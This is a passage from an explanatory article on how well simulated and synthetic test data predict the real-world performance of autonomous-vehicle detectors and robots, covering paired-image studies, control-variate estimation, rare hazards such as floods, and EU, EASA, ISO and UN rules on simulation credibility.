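| Synthetic copies | FCOS detector | Faster R-CNN detector | SSD300 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA style | 105–123 | 215–244 | 105–130 |
| Generated from outlines | 216–231 | 475–512 | 107–117 |
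| Generated from depth | 230–240 | 592–610 | 240–256 |

The choice of generator usually mattered more than the image settings. Even the best combination left more than one inconsistency per photograph. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a developer who changes the detector has to measure fidelity again.

The count weights two errors equally, although their consequences differ. If the detector finds a car only in the synthetic image, simulated testing would hide a dangerous miss, while if it finds a car only in the real image, simulated testing would show a miss that doesn't occur on the real image. A safety assessment should report the two errors separately.

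Cheng and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same 90 pairs, so the best results are somewhat optimistic. They assume, but have not tested, that the settings also suit scenes without a real counterpart. Because the copies take their content from the photographs, the experiment measures the appearance gap, and a generator could score perfectly on such pairs even if it never produced an image of a flood.

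Pairing is harder when the generator creates the whole scene. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT to describe the photographs and the image generator DALL-E 3 to generate new images from the descriptions. They could not precisely control the number or positions of the vehicles, so they instead compared how often a detector missed nearby objects in each set.

### Correlated scores, different errors

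In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) used pairs of real and synthetic images to find out whether a network's test results on synthetic street scenes carry over to real ones. The network labels every pixel and was trained on real Cityscapes images. They took the label maps of 500 other Cityscapes images and used a generative model to produce a new image from each map, so that both images in a pair had the same objects in the same places. They also made 15,000 pairs from unlabelled video, using another network's predictions as labels.

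The correlation between the network's scores on real and synthetic images was about 0.7 for cars and for pedestrians. If it labelled the cars poorly in a synthetic image, it also tended to label them poorly in the real one. The correlation for per-image mIoU was only 0.40 in the smaller set and 0.46 in the larger one. The smaller set had too few trains to calculate a correlation for that class.

A correlation of 0.7 means that a straight-line prediction from the synthetic score accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the real score. Scores can differ even when they are perfectly correlated. If a detector misses exactly twice as many pedestrians in every real scene as in its synthetic copy, the correlation is 1, but the synthetic miss rate is half the real one.

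The network's scores on real and synthetic images rose and fell together, but Rosenzweig and colleagues also tested whether it made the same kinds of error on both. For each region in its predictions, they calculated 35 quantities, such as the region's size and the network's uncertainty inside it and along its edge. A program then learned simple rules for predicting from these quantities whether the input had been real or synthetic. The rules were fairly accurate for most classes, and on average more accurate for regions that the network had labelled completely wrongly. The classifier never used the images, so its success shows that the network's mistakes differed between the two sets and can't be dismissed as the detection of harmless rendering traces.

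Developers can therefore use such synthetic tests to look for scenes where the network is likely to do badly, but not to predict exactly how it will fail. A pedestrian with a blurred outline can get the same score as one whose legs the network labels as road, but the car may decide differently in each case.

The study also converted street layouts from CARLA into images with the same generative model. The network's mIoU on these images was 19.6%, about 7 percentage points lower than on the synthetic copies of the 500 Cityscapes images. The CARLA-based images had no real counterparts, so the drop could reflect harder scenes, worse images or both. One of them contained an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign.

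### Combining real and simulated tests

A correlation between paired tests also lets engineers use cheap simulations to make an estimate from real tests more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply a standard statistical method called control variates. The tester needs *n* scenes with both a real result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and *k* further scenes with a simulated result only. The estimate of the real average is

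average of (*F* − *βG*) over the *n* pairs + average of *βG* over the *k* further scenes

Suppose a car keeps an average distance of 10.5 metres from the nearest vehicle in 1,000 real tests, and 11.0 metres in simulations of the same scenes. Over 100,000 further simulated scenes, the average is 10.8 metres. The simulated average for the 1,000 test scenes is 0.2 metres higher, so those scenes were easier than usual. With *β* = 0.9, the tester subtracts 0.9 × 0.2 from the real average and gets 10.32 metres. The simulator's constant half-metre error cancels because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

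The best *β* is the slope of the line that predicts real results from simulated ones, multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*). If *ρ* is the correlation between *F* and *G*, the variance of the estimate is then

variance from the real tests alone × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*))

With a correlation of 0.7 and abundant simulated tests, *k*/(*k* + *n*) is close to 1 and the variance falls to about 1 − 0.49 = 51% of its value with real tests alone. A thousand real tests then give the same precision as about 1,960 (1,000/0.51) would without simulation. With only 1,000 further simulated tests, the variance falls to 75.5%, and the thousand real tests are equivalent to about 1,320.

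Luo and colleagues tested the method on a self-driving car at intersections, with 138 pairs and 781 further simulations. The correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and the result was as precise as one from 807 real tests. The simulator reconstructed the recorded scenes, which helps explain the close agreement.

For a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, and a dozen more real tests would have achieved the same reduction. They calculate that the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests (200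 instead of 145), but they apparently don't count the 50 pairs used to train the model.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robots that handle objects. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) explains how to get a confidence interval from this method without assuming a large sample. The tester calculates one interval for the average simulated result and another for the average difference between paired real and simulated results, then adds them. The interval for the difference gets about nine-tenths of the permitted error probability because pairs are scarcer than simulations.

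For pass-or-fail tests, the correlation between real and simulated results depends on how often the simulator reproduces individual failures. Suppose a car fails 1 in 1,000 tests both in reality and in simulation. If 70% of the real failures recur when the simulator runs the same scenes, the correlation is about 0.7. If only 10% recur, the correlation is about 0.1, and simulation reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by at most 1%, even though the simulator's overall failure rate is exactly right.

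### Hazards without a real pair

The real average equals the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated results, which can be estimated only from pairs of real and simulated results for the same scene. If a hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 scenes, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs have a 90% chance of containing none, and the estimated difference then comes entirely from ordinary scenes. A simulator that closely matches reality on dry roads would show a high correlation with real results in those pairs, even if it wrongly treats deep water as passable.

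If the tester wants the failure rate for a particular hazard, *n* is the number of real tests of that hazard. With four pairs of real and simulated tests and a correlation of 0.7, unlimited simulation gives an estimate about as precise as one from eight real tests alone. The formula can't give an estimate without any real tests of the hazard.

Engineers can create pairs of real and simulated data for some hazards by staging them, for example by pulling a child-sized dummy across a test track and simulating the same test. This checks the simulator's braking and sensor models under dangerous conditions, although a dummy doesn't hesitate or turn back as a child might. Calibrating the simulator on staged tests can improve it, but engineers need a separate set of pairs to measure the remaining error.

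Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not capture safety-critical failures in the tail. The method also assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the target domain, but companies often collect "interesting" scenes on purpose. Testers who know how much they oversampled such scenes can correct for this with importance weights.

### What rules and standards require

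Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and decide how to address them. The article sets no numerical measure of representativeness and doesn't mention rare cases. A dataset that matches ordinary traffic could be representative without including any floods, so the requirements on completeness and gaps are the better basis for demanding flood data.

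These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle and aviation law.

For aircraft, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives more specific guidance on rare cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It tells applicants to define the operational design domain, show that their data are complete and representative for it, and include edge and corner cases in robustness tests. This guidance is not legally binding. In late 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

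ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a voluntary document that ranks below a full international standard. Developers who follow it derive dataset requirements from a safety analysis, then check the data against them. Rare cases are addressed mainly through a related standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera.

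The United Nations adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also use virtual testing tools that meet credibility criteria, and must monitor and report the system's performance after deployment. Monitoring matters because a large fleet will encounter rare events that no test included.

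The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, does not provide for this. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN Regulation as number 185. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

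Credibility criteria are most useful if they require manufacturers to state the limits of a simulator's validity. A proposal from 10 June 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For example, a manufacturer that knew its simulator did not model standing water would have to disclose this.

The UN rules address rare cases less directly than EASA does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance on the credibility of simulations and on how systems should perform in ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. But critical situations are not always rare. A manufacturer could test thousands of sudden cut-ins, which are critical but fairly common, without testing a flooded road. The working party planned to discuss a revised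 version of the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
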